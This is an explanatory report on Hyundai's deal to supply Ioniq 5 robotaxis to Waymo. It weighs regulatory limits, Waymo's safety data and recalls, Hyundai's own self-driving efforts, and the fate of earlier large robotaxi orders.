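On 11 November, the DMV added a freeway ban to Waymo's permit, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The department has given no timetable. Waymo then also withdrew from freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin to "evaluate our performance", a spokesperson said in Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). It had not returned by 30 November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

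The ban could also slow the Ioniq 5's approval for freeways. KQED reports that the ban covers testing as well as passenger service, while Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Both reports could be true if the ban applies only to driverless tests, or if Waymo has moved its testing to other states.

### Can Hyundai export them?

In the EU, an authority has to approve a car model before companies can sell it. This type approval normally allows unlimited sales across the union, but Popa reports that the EU limits fully automated cars to 1,500 a year per vehicle type. This matches the limit for cars approved in small series under the general type-approval law, Regulation (EU) 2018/858. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 contains the technical requirements for the driving system.

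At that rate, Hyundai would need more than 13 years to sell 20,000 Ioniq 5s in Europe. Waymo could partly get around the restriction by using several models, since each type has its own limit of 1,500, but the extra sales would go to Toyota or another Hyundai competitor.

Individual countries can also approve driverless services within their own borders. Germany passed a law for Level 4 services in 2021. A company needs a federal permit for the vehicle and a local authority's approval for the area where it will operate. It must also employ technical supervisors who can shut a vehicle down remotely. According to Popa, Waymo plans to use this process in Munich and is aiming for late 2027. German approval would not let its cars carry passengers across the Austrian border to Salzburg.

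The United Kingdom passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but planned to bring it fully into force only in the second half of 2027. In the meantime, companies can apply for permits to run pilot passenger services. Under the Act, self-driving cars must be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. Japan has allowed Level 4 services since 2023, with permission from the authorities in each prefecture. Waymo has plans for London and Tokyo.

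### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo's best argument to all these regulators is its crash record. On 24 September 2026, Waymo published results for 270 million miles without a human driver. The data covers driving through June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives the results from Waymo's safety data page.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Estimated crashes avoided |
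|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. It takes its own crash data from the reports that federal rules require and estimates the human crash rate from police reports and traffic volumes in the same counties. Some areas are more dangerous than others, so Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the areas where its cars drive most.

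Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so for the injury figure Waymo assumes that 32% of crashes are missing and raises the human rate to compensate. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%, compared with 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for its airbag or serious-injury figures.

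The serious-injury result is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. That gap is much too large to be luck, but two or three more crashes would noticeably change the percentage reduction. Waymo also hasn't driven far enough to establish whether it prevents deaths. At the US rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about three would be expected over Waymo's whole distance, which is too few for a useful comparison.

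Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The latest covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, as eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, said in a comment Waymo published in June that consistent results across different places strengthened the conclusions.

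Some safety advocates consider the data incomplete and question how Waymo presents its technology, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026).

The human average includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars with few safety features, so a sober professional in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. Waymo says that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody publishes enough data on taxi drivers to make the other comparison. If careful drivers in modern cars had half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than theirs.

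The gaps in coverage matter more for Hyundai's order. The figures for human drivers exclude freeways, so the results don't show whether Waymo is safer there. The five areas have little snow, and the data leaves out most of the cities Waymo entered in 2026. The Ioniq 5 contributed no miles and has no safety record yet as a driverless car.

### School buses and other recalls

Crash statistics do not include traffic violations in which the car hits nothing. Most of Waymo's recent trouble with regulators has involved such violations.

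In September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta illegally passed a school bus that had stopped to let children off. NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2,000 cars, its third into Waymo, CBT News reported. Waymo had installed new software in all its cars by 17 November, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, and it recalled 3,067 of them in December. In a software recall, the company notifies NHTSA of the fault and sends the cars an update, so they rarely need to go to a garage.

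Authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but Waymo declined because it believed the software update was sufficient (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). Austin's school district recorded more violations after the recall, bringing its total to 23, according to Education Week (2026).

One of the later incidents shows why new software may not be enough. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether the bus's signals were on. The worker, in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human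 drivers clearly make this mistake too. But Waymo will need many more remote workers as its fleet grows, and their mistakes can undo a correct decision by the software.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the 2025 recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had fixed every car, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

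The table lists Waymo's recalls for school buses, freeway closures and police signals.

| Recall | Fault | Cars | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software updated; NHTSA is checking whether it worked |
| June 2026 | Entering closed freeway construction zones | More than 3,800 | Software updated; similar incidents from October |
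| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway driving switched off; no permanent fix |
| November 2026 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Software updated before the recall |

Before the June recall, some cars had driven past signs closing the ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault in November. It had also recalled its cars earlier in 2026 over flooded roads, and Rivers notes that it restricted where they could drive then too. These restrictions protect people while engineers look for a fix, but they reduce the number of trips the cars can make.

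The November recalls also give a recent count of the fleet, since Rivers understands them to cover every Waymo. (The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 cars, but that may be the total from June.) If Waymo had 4,488 cars in late November, it needed about 3,500 more to reach its reported target of 8,000 by the end of the year, and it will almost certainly miss that target.

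### What happens when the fleet is ten times larger?

Waymo's cars share most of their software, so if one misreads a lane closure, thousands of others would probably do the same in the same place. Human drivers have different weaknesses, so we can't infer much about one driver from another's failure to notice a closure. Both November recalls cover the fifth- and sixth-generation systems, so an Ioniq 5 in service then would probably have been included in both.

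If Waymo had ten times as many cars using freeways in the same way, its eight closed-lane incidents in 37 days would become about 80, or roughly two a day. Regulators who banned Waymo from freeways after a few incidents in one week would be unlikely to tolerate that. To keep the number of incidents constant, Waymo would have to make them ten times rarer per mile.

Crashes would multiply too, even if Waymo stayed as safe as it is now. At its present rate, Waymo would have about three injury crashes a week if it drove 4 million miles a week, and about 27 if it drove 40 million. Human drivers would have about 150 over 40 million miles, but the public wouldn't hear about the crashes that were avoided. Crashes causing serious injury or death would increase from about one every five months to about one every two weeks.

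Shared software also has advantages. Waymo can correct a fault in every car within days, much faster than anyone could retrain a million drivers. It would also find rare problems sooner with a larger fleet. A situation that occurs once in 100 million miles would take Waymo an average of 25 weeks to encounter at 4 million miles a week, but two and a half weeks at 40 million. The company can reduce the danger from new software by trying it in a small part of the fleet first, though that only helps if the problem appears during the trial.

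A fault in Hyundai's backup steering or brakes would affect only the Ioniq 5s, but a software update might not fix it. Mechanics might have to replace parts in thousands of cars, probably at Hyundai's expense.

### Which limit comes first?

In the United States, Waymo must first approve the Ioniq 5 for driverless use. After that, the most important legal restriction is the freeway ban, if it is still in force. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its markets, but those include San Francisco and Los Angeles, where it has its largest fleets. The ban does not prevent Waymo from buying more cars, but it gives Waymo less reason to expand those fleets, because cars that have to avoid freeways take longer on many trips and give fewer rides a day.

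A wider ban in California would be far more serious because more than half of Waymo's cars are there. It looks unlikely while the cars injure so few people on ordinary streets. A serious crash in a construction zone or beside a school bus could quickly make a ban more likely, since Waymo has already told regulators it had fixed how its cars handle both situations and then had more incidents.

Waymo first needs permission to start in Europe. The EU limit of 1,500 cars a year would then be enough to equip one city on the scale of San Francisco. The limit would hold Hyundai back if Waymo wanted to equip a second such city in the same year, unless national approvals covered the extra cars.

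## Why does Hyundai build cars for Waymo while running its own robotaxi company?

Hyundai helped found its robotaxi company, Motional, four years before it signed with Waymo. Motional and Waymo now compete in Las Vegas. Motional has too few cars carrying passengers to keep an assembly line busy, but Waymo might keep one busy. Hyundai keeps Motional and its other self-driving projects because it doesn't want to rely on other companies' software permanently.

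### Motional's slow start

In *Hyundai Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Service*, George (2026) traces Motional to nuTonomy and Ottomatika, two start-ups with roots at MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. The car-parts company Aptiv, formerly Delphi, bought them and formed a joint venture with Hyundai in 2020. Each partner committed $2 billion. In 2022, Motional signed a ten-year agreement with Uber and began carrying passengers in Las Vegas with staff behind the wheel. It gave more than 130,000 rides in its early pilots, according to Focal News' *Motional, Uber launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026).

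Aptiv stopped funding Motional in 2024. Hyundai spent about $1 billion that year to raise its stake, 최 reports. Motional halted its commercial service and cut roughly 40% of its staff, according to The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026).

By the middle of 2025, Hyundai Motor Group owned 86.6% of Motional and had invested nearly 5 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai hits a pothole on the road to robotaxis* (2025). The newspaper reported that Motional had accumulated losses of 2.3 trillion won by then. Dallas Express reported a smaller figure for several Hyundai affiliates combined, probably because the two figures cover different periods or different shares of the losses.

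Hyundai announced the Waymo partnership in October 2024, a few months after the cuts at Motional, its own robotaxi company. The timing suggests that Hyundai turned to Waymo partly because Motional could not buy many cars.

Laura Major, who became Motional's chief executive in 2025, told George that the old system could have driven safely without a human but was "not cost-efficient enough to create a profitable business". Adapting it to each new city also took too much work. Motional rebuilt its software around end-to-end AI, in which a neural network learns from recorded driving how to turn sensor readings into driving decisions. Older systems divide the job among separate programs that recognise objects, predict their movements and choose a path, often using hand-written rules. Motional has kept some rules as a safeguard for unusual situations.

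Major expects the new software to adapt to other cities much more easily. That would remove one of the main costs of expansion, but Motional has not yet shown this with paying passengers in a second city.

### What is running in Las Vegas?

Motional returned to Uber's app on 13 March 2026, again with a person behind the wheel, and began running its cars without one on 2 December. The cars serve pickup points along the Las Vegas Strip, downtown and in several shopping districts, but don't yet go to the airport. They run daily from noon to 10 p.m., according to Dnistran in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*. Uber charges the ordinary fare, and passengers can ask for a human driver instead.

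Dnistran reports that Motional had only "a handful" of cars at launch. An automated news summary, AiSeek's *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026), puts the number below 24. Motional says it aims to have hundreds of robotaxis in Las Vegas and Pittsburgh by the end of 2026, but that total includes cars for testing and development.

Permits leave plenty of room for growth. In August, Nevada's regulator allowed an Uber subsidiary to run up to 1,000 driverless cars around Las Vegas in the first year, the same limit it gave Waymo.

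Motional has driven just over a million autonomous miles in Las Vegas, many of them with a human ready to take over. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in less than two days. The gap in ability is smaller than the gap in mileage, because simulation and better AI can make up for some missing experience, but Motional still has far less evidence about rare and dangerous situations.

Motional plans to enter more cities in 2027, according to 新浪汽车's *基于艾尼氪5打造，现代2026Q4交付首批Waymo自动驾驶出租车* (2026). AiSeek adds that rapid growth depends on cheaper sensors and computers, and on a next-generation vehicle Motional expects to develop with Hyundai. If so, Motional will probably never need as many Ioniq 5s as Muñoz has promised Waymo.

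### The software for ordinary cars

Hyundai bought its software subsidiary, 42dot, in 2022. 42dot's chief, Song Chang-hyeon (also known as Chang Song), announced the Waymo agreement. Song left in late 2025, and InsideEVs' *Hyundai's Next Act* cites Korean reports that linked the departure to slow progress in self-driving.

Hyundai had repeatedly postponed Level 3 automation, which lets drivers stop watching the road in some conditions but requires them to take over when alerted. 42dot had also closed TAP!, an app for booking rides in self-driving vehicles. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the service carried about 45,700 people in about 28 months, or roughly 54 a day.

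Park Min-woo now runs both 42dot and the division that develops Hyundai and Kia's future vehicle technology. At a media day on 11 September 2026, the group presented a two-track plan (김, 2026, *2028년 엔비디아, 2029년 자체 '아트리아 AI'…현대차그룹, 자율주행 '투트랙' 양산 속도전*). Hyundai will put Nvidia's technology into cars for the public in the first half of 2028, starting with Level 2+ features. More capable "Level 2++" cars will follow in the second half, and cars with the group's own end-to-end system, Atria AI, are due in late 2029. The extra plus sign is an industry label, and the driver remains responsible at both levels.

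The Nvidia deal also covers robotaxis, though less firmly. Hyundai Motor Group's *Hyundai Motor, Kia and NVIDIA Expand Strategic Partnership* (2026) says the group will base everything from Level 2 to Level 4 on Nvidia's Drive Hyperion platform, and that Motional will "advance discussions" about using Nvidia's technology. A disclaimer adds that the companies still had to settle the terms in a separate agreement.

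Atria needs driving data. 42dot has about 20 test cars, each with eight cameras and one radar, according to 최 (2026), in *사람 눈 대신 카메라가 본다…현대차 SDV 테스트카의 자율주행은[현장]*. When something unexpected happens, a test car sends 42dot a recording of the seconds before and after it, which 42dot uses to retrain the software. Another 40 or so Ioniq 5s collect data for at least 80 hours a week each. If those 40 cars averaged 20 miles an hour, they would cover 64,000 miles a week. Waymo's fleet covers more than 60 times that distance.

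In June, Park argued that the group could close the gap because it builds about 8 million vehicles a year (설, 2026, *현대차 박민우 "자율주행 예외 데이터, 연간 800만대 양산 체계로 극복"*). Tesla has shown that customers' cars can supply huge amounts of data. But Hyundai's sales will give Atria little help until its cars have suitable sensors and computers, and the first models with Nvidia's system are more than a year away.

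### A failed test and an admission

Hyundai failed a driving evaluation in Korea on the same day that Motional removed its drivers in Las Vegas. The Korea Automobile Testing & Research Institute ran the test in the Gwangju area, and Hyundai had to postpone its demonstration on public roads there (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai's 2-track self-driving bid risks losing control of software future*).

The failure kept Hyundai out of the start of a government trial that suits its needs well. *Gwangju to launch real-road autonomous car trial* (Ko, 2026) reports that the transport ministry plans to have 200 self-driving cars on the city's roads by January, with safety drivers aboard through the first half of 2027. 42dot had prepared an Ioniq 5 robotaxi for the trial and intended to test a Level 4 version of Atria. Lee doesn't give a score or a reason for the failure, so it could reflect a serious weakness or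 a fault that engineers can fix quickly.

The next day, the group's executive chair, Chung Euisun, told reporters "it is true that we are lagging behind" Tesla and Chinese carmakers in self-driving, as Nam reports. He said hardware and software engineers had struggled to work together because people at a traditional carmaker think differently. He also said the group could catch up in about two years.

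Two to two and a half years from December 2026 is between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2029. Atria isn't due in customers' cars until after that, so if Hyundai catches up on Chung's schedule, it will have done so mostly with Nvidia's software.

Some of the group's projects also overlap. Motional and 42dot are each developing a Level 4 system for the Ioniq 5, and Motional's cars may also use Nvidia's technology. 新浪汽车 reports a plan for Hyundai, Kia, 42dot and Motional to collect data to one standard so that each can use the others' recordings. That would reduce duplicated work, but Hyundai would still have to choose which system to back if it can't afford them all.

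### What does a robotaxi foundry sell?

Hyundai's foundry business separates the vehicle from the driving software, according to 김 (2026) in *현대차, 자율주행차도 위탁생산…현대차, 'AV 파운드리' 사업 확대*. Hyundai supplies cars and platforms that can run another company's system while continuing to develop its own.

Hyundai is trying something similar with trucks. Hyundai and Kia will give Korean self-driving companies heavy trucks with customised control units for trials in 2027 on routes of about 100 and 400 kilometres, according to *Hyundai Motor, Kia to launch Level 4 autonomous truck trials* (Lee, 2026).

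The comparison with chipmaking has some merit. Few chip designers can afford a factory, so a contract manufacturer builds one and spreads the cost over many customers. Waymo avoids paying for a car plant, and Hyundai can use the same plant and much of the same engineering for several self-driving companies. In both industries, the customer keeps the design that distinguishes its product.

Waymo buys a modified version of Hyundai's design, whereas a chip foundry makes the customer's design. The arrangement is more like selling a van to an ambulance company that fits its own equipment. This helps Hyundai because it can sell most of the same car to the public and doesn't have to design a new one for each customer.

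Bargaining power is a bigger difference. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so customers wait for capacity and pay high prices. Waymo can choose among several carmakers. Adding backup brakes to an electric car takes skill and time, but more companies can do it than can make advanced chips.

TSMC, the largest chip foundry, sells no chips of its own, so customers can hand over their designs without helping a competitor. But Hyundai controls Motional, which competes with Waymo. Waymo works with Hyundai anyway, probably because Motional is so small and Waymo doesn't need to give Hyundai its software. Other customers might be more cautious if Motional grew.

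### Who else has ordered?

Muñoz said in San Jose that other self-driving companies had expressed interest, but named none. At the August investor day, Hyundai had said that it would expand the foundry business, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor to launch more than 100 new models by 2030*. The known users of the Ioniq 5 for self-driving work are a mixed group:

| User | What it does with the car | Outside robotaxi customer? |
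|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Tests it for its ride service; Muñoz expects "tens of thousands" | Yes |
| Avride | Uses it as a robotaxi | Yes |
| Motional | Runs a small driverless service in Las Vegas | No, Hyundai controls it |
| 42dot | Collects data with about 40 cars and has prepared a robotaxi for Gwangju | No, Hyundai owns it |
| Uber | Planned to collect data with 500 cars in 2026 | No, these cars record data for self-driving companies |

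Avride, a start-up based in Austin, Texas, appears to be Hyundai's only publicly known outside robotaxi customer besides Waymo. InsideEVs reports that Hyundai supplies Avride's cars.

Uber's 500 cars record driving data for companies including Avride, Waymo and China's WeRide, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Uber to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric SUV with sensors*. The engineering company Roush adds the cameras, lidar and radar. Unlike a robotaxi, a car that only records data doesn't need backup steering or powered doors, so Uber could have used ordinary Ioniq 5s. The order is therefore stronger evidence of the model's popularity with self-driving engineers than of demand for the foundry.

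For now, the foundry depends on Waymo for nearly all its volume. Other interested companies could place orders, but companies choosing a vehicle often talk to several carmakers and buy from one.

### Who keeps the driving data?

Neither Waymo nor Hyundai appears to have announced any arrangement to share the data that Waymo's Ioniq 5s collect. Hyundai Motor Group describes a cycle of gathering data from its own vehicles, training its AI and putting the improved software into production cars, but it doesn't mention Waymo in that plan. The data standard that 新浪汽车 describes covers only companies within the group.

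Waymo very probably doesn't share the recordings from its Hyundai cars with Hyundai, since the sensors and computers are Waymo's own. It says it gives Zeekr, which builds its Ojai robotaxi, no access to that car's data, and it would have even more reason to refuse Hyundai, which is developing competing software.

Hyundai may still receive data about the car itself, such as battery wear, brake temperatures and door faults. It would need some of this data to handle warranty claims, and could also use it to build better robotaxis for Motional and others. But Hyundai would learn almost nothing from it about how to recognise a hidden pedestrian or when to pull into traffic.

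Even full access to Waymo's recordings would not give Hyundai a working self-driving system. Atria's test cars have no lidar and fewer cameras than Waymo's, so engineers would have to convert the data before training on it. The recordings of rare events would still be extremely valuable.

### Is Hyundai making itself replaceable?

If Hyundai supplies everyone, it can earn money without having to guess which software will win. It has already spent about $3.5 billion on Motional. At the $3,000 profit per car calculated earlier from a 6% margin, Hyundai would have to sell almost 1.2 million robotaxis to earn that back. Motional has only a handful of driverless taxis, so Hyundai has good reason to also sell cars to Waymo, which already has thousands.

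Building robotaxis for other companies pays off for Hyundai only if the winners buy their cars from outside manufacturers, and at present that mainly means Waymo. Tesla and Zoox build their own vehicles, and Chinese robotaxi companies have cheap cars at home. If one of them takes most of the market, Hyundai will earn nothing from building robotaxis for others.

The argument against building cars for Waymo is that Hyundai gets the least valuable part of the business. Hyundai earns its $3,000 on each car only once. A robotaxi that gives 18 rides a day for five years and earns $5 on each, after paying for the car and its running costs, would bring its operator about $164,000. Passengers also book through the operator's app and may not care who made the car, so if Waymo switches to a Toyota, Hyundai has no customers of its own to take with it.

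That $164,000 also has to pay for the software, and Waymo still loses money after 17 years. Hyundai is giving up a large possible profit, but it is also avoiding a large, certain expense. Refusing to sell to Waymo wouldn't change this, because Waymo could buy other cars and Hyundai's software would be no better. Even in Las Vegas, where Motional competes with Waymo, it would gain little if Waymo had to use a different car.

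Relying on Nvidia for ordinary cars could be riskier for Hyundai than relying on Waymo for orders. Even 25,000 robotaxis a year would be less than half a percent of the vehicles Hyundai wants to sell in 2030. If drivers start choosing cars for their self-driving features, a carmaker without good software of its own could lose sales across its range or have to pay Nvidia whatever it asks. An industry official told Lee that using Nvidia's platform until Atria is ready is pragmatic, but that foreign competitors could advance further in the meantime. The official also thought Hyundai could use its factories and sales network to spread the technology quickly once its software was good enough.

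Toyota may have found a better compromise, since it and Waymo are also exploring automated driving for private cars. Hyundai has announced nothing similar. It has kept more freedom to develop its own system, Atria, but now has to make it work.

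## What became of earlier robotaxi orders of this size?

Waymo has announced orders this large twice before, both in the spring of 2018. It planned to take up to 62,000 Pacifica minivans from Fiat Chrysler and up to 20,000 I-Pace SUVs from Jaguar. It ended up with fewer than 1,000 of the minivans and about 3,900 of the Jaguars, most of which arrived years late.

### The Pacifica minivans

On 31 May 2018, Fiat Chrysler, now part of Stellantis, and Waymo announced an agreement to add "up to 62,000" Pacifica Hybrids to Waymo's fleet. Deliveries would begin late that year, according to Stellantis' *FCA US LLC Expands Partnership With Waymo* (2018). Fortune (2018) reported that the companies set no end date and that Waymo would not discuss the terms.

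Fiat Chrysler had already delivered 600 minivans by then. Waymo took fewer than 1,000 in total, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Pacifica Hybrids Are Going Away In Favor Of An All-EV Fleet*, so the new agreement produced fewer than 400, or less than 1% of the maximum. The total also fell short of the "thousands" of minivans the companies had promised in January 2018.

Waymo retired the minivans in 2023 because it wanted an all-electric fleet, but it had probably bought so few in the previous five years because it had no use for more. Jalopnik notes that Waymo had only about 700 vehicles of all kinds in early 2022, and many of those were idle.

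### The Jaguars

Jaguar Land Rover (2018) said it would build up to 20,000 I-Paces for Waymo "in the first two years of production", and that the cars would join the driverless service from 2020. It said they could serve a million trips a day, or 50 per car. In October 2026, Waymo's fleet of about 4,000 cars averaged about 18 rides per car a day.

If the two years began in 2020, they ended in 2022. Waymo had 700 vehicles at the start of 2022. Even if all of them were Jaguars, that was only 3.5% of the 20,000.

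Demand did eventually grow. In May 2025, Waymo had more than 1,500 vehicles in service and planned to equip over 2,000 more I-Paces by the end of 2026. A year later, it had at least 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation system, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). TechNewsWorld's *Waymo Builds Arizona Factory To Grow Robotaxi Fleet* identifies that as the system on the I-Pace. The recall covered only cars that could use freeways without a driver, so the number of I-Paces may be slightly higher. That is still only about a fifth of the order, four years after the deadline.

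Waymo could no longer buy Jaguars by the time it needed more. Production of the I-Pace was due to end in December 2024, InsideEVs reported, and Waymo received its last one early in 2025. The model had never sold well. It sold just over 17,000 worldwide in 2019, its best year, and its total was expected to reach roughly 70,000. The 16,000 cars that Waymo didn't take would have raised that total by nearly a quarter, but they might not have saved the model, since Jaguar was dropping most of its others too.

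Hyundai could face a similar timing problem. The Ioniq 5 went on sale in 2021, and if it lasted only as long as the I-Pace, production would end in 2027. Hyundai has much more reason to keep making it, because Americans alone bought about 47,000 in 2025. But if Waymo's orders stretch into the 2030s, some of the "tens of thousands" may have to be a successor model, and Waymo would need to repeat its testing.

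### Is "tens of thousands" a stronger promise than "up to"?

"Up to 62,000" minivans is a maximum, so the phrase would be accurate even if Waymo had bought none. Muñoz's "tens of thousands" is a stronger claim because it implies at least 20,000 cars.

Muñoz's figure has weaker backing, however. Waymo endorsed both of the 2018 figures in written announcements that quoted its chief executive, John Krafcik. Muñoz gave his figure aloud, speaking only for Hyundai, the supplier, and didn't give a date. The earlier orders weren't filled despite Waymo's written, public support, so a remark by a supplier's chief executive shouldn't inspire more confidence.

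People also tend to drop the qualifications when they repeat these numbers, as they did with the unconfirmed report of 50,000 Ioniq 5s. Jalopnik, for example, later described the 2018 agreement as a deal "to buy 62,000" minivans.

If Waymo took the same share of 50,000 Ioniq 5s as it did of the Jaguars, Hyundai would sell it about 9,700. At the Pacifica's rate, the number would be about 300. Two orders from the same year can't support a forecast, especially since Waymo is now a very different company, but they show that it can end up buying far fewer cars than announced.

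### Carmakers that owned the robotaxi company

General Motors tried to build both the vehicle and the service. It bought the self-driving start-up Cruise in 2016, and by 2021 Cruise was aiming for a million vehicles by 2030, according to SlashGear's *GM's Cruise Just Made An Audacious Autonomous EV Prediction*. GM expected Cruise to bring in up to $50 billion a year in revenue. Its main vehicle was to be the Origin, a purpose-built electric van without a steering wheel or pedals. GM had built only "hundreds" when it paused production in November 2023, InsideEVs reported. A month earlier, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco had run over a woman and dragged her about 20 feet, and regulators accused the company of withholding information about the accident. In July 2024, GM shelved the Origin in favour of the Chevrolet Bolt, an ordinary electric car (Fortune, 2024), and took a $583 million charge,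 according to The Daily Upside. That December it stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion.

Ford said in 2016 that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing by 2021. In 2017 it committed $1 billion to Argo AI, a self-driving company in Pittsburgh, and Volkswagen later added $2.6 billion in cash and other assets. The two carmakers closed Argo in October 2022, before it had a large commercial service, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off, and Ford moved its effort to driver assistance.

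The accident was only one reason Cruise closed. GM (2024) blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024) points out that Cruise had only one major competitor, Waymo, but also reports that Cruise cost GM $1.3 billion that year and brought in little revenue. Richard Bishop, a consultant who follows the industry, told Mathews that Cruise could probably have built a large fleet, but that profits were "way out there". The accident delayed profits further, and GM was no longer willing to fund Cruise in the meantime.

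Hyundai has less to lose on Waymo's cars than GM had on the Origin. Hyundai isn't funding Waymo's service, and it can sell the ordinary Ioniq 5 to the public, whereas GM could not have sold the Origin to private buyers. But Hyundai's orders still depend on Alphabet's willingness to fund Waymo, and GM eventually stopped funding Cruise.

### Who else is promising robotaxis now?

Uber has made the largest comparable deals. In July 2025, it announced a programme with the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro. According to Nuro (2025), Uber "aims to deploy 20,000 or more" Lucids over six years. By March 2026, Fortune (2026) was describing the same deal as "up to 20,000", which turned the minimum Uber had aimed for into a maximum.

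The partners also expected to launch in their first American city in 2026. Kothari reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that they now plan to carry paying passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area in the first quarter of 2027. They had been testing more than 100 cars with supervisors aboard, and on 24 November they announced the first tests without supervisors.

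Lucid needs its robotaxi order much more than Hyundai needs its own. Lucid cut production by 38%, to 2,954 cars, in the third quarter of 2026 while it cleared unsold stock (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid (LCID) Q3 deliveries drop 7% as it slashes production by 38%*). Spread evenly over six years, 20,000 robotaxis would come to about 830 a quarter, or about 28% of that output.

Uber's agreement with Rivian is easier to interpret because the companies separated expected purchases from optional ones. They said in March 2026 that Uber or its fleet partners were "expected to purchase" 10,000 driverless R2 SUVs, with an option on up to 40,000 more in 2030. Uber can therefore decline four-fifths of the 50,000 in the headline. The first cars would go to San Francisco and Miami in 2028.

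Most of Uber's planned investment in Rivian also depends on the self-driving system meeting performance targets. TFLcar's *Rivian and Uber Strike $1.25 Billion Deal for Up to 50,000 R2* (2026) puts the first instalment at $300 million. The $1.25 billion is an investment in the company and does not cover the price of the cars, although the title could suggest that it does.

Stellantis, Fiat Chrysler's successor, is also trying again. In October 2025 it announced plans with Nvidia and Uber for at least 5,000 robotaxis, with production starting in 2028. That minimum is less than a tenth of the number Fiat Chrysler announced with Waymo.

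Tesla makes the Cybercab for its own robotaxi business, so there is no supply contract to compare. TFLcar reported in March that serial production had begun. Elon Musk has talked of eventually making two million a year, but in 2019 he predicted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Unlike the Ioniq 5, the Cybercab has no steering wheel, which is another obstacle and has already drawn a federal investigation.

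The table compares these plans with Waymo's. No buyer in the table is publicly known to have made a binding commitment to buy the full number of vehicles.

| Buyer | Builder and model | Number announced | Deadline | Binding purchase? | Delivered by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Fiat Chrysler Pacifica | Up to 62,000 | None given | Terms not disclosed | Fewer than 400 after the announcement |
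| Waymo | Jaguar I-Pace | Up to 20,000 | First two years of production | None disclosed | At least 3,871 |
| Waymo | Hyundai Ioniq 5 | "Tens of thousands" | None given | None disclosed | Test cars; total unknown |
| Uber | Lucid, with Nuro's system | 20,000 or more | Six years | No, an aim | More than 100 test cars |
| Uber or its partners | Rivian R2 | 10,000, plus up to 40,000 | First cities in 2028; option in 2030 | "Expected" purchase, then an option | None known |
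| Uber | Stellantis | At least 5,000 | Production from 2028 | None known | None known |
| Tesla | Tesla Cybercab | No outside order | None | Not applicable | Unknown |

Waymo is more likely to be using several thousand Ioniq 5s by the end of 2028 than Uber is to have as many Rivians, even though Hyundai's plan looks less definite on paper than Uber's. Waymo, Hyundai's customer, already carries the public in 15 cities with its self-driving system. Nuro has only just begun driverless tests of its system in the Lucid, and Rivian still has to finish its own.

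### What has changed since 2018?

The biggest change is that Waymo now has customers. When it announced the Pacifica and Jaguar orders, it had not yet opened its service to the public, so nobody knew how many people would pay for a driverless ride or how many rides a car could give in a day. It now provides half a million paid rides a week. It can still overestimate demand, but it can base its estimates on ridership in the cities where it operates.

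Waymo's fleet would also have to grow by a smaller multiple this time. Fiat Chrysler had delivered 600 minivans when it announced up to 62,000 more, so filling the order would have meant a hundredfold increase. Waymo had about 4,500 vehicles in November 2026. If it kept all of them, adding 20,000 Ioniq 5s would make its fleet five to six times as large, and adding 50,000 would make it about 12 times as large.

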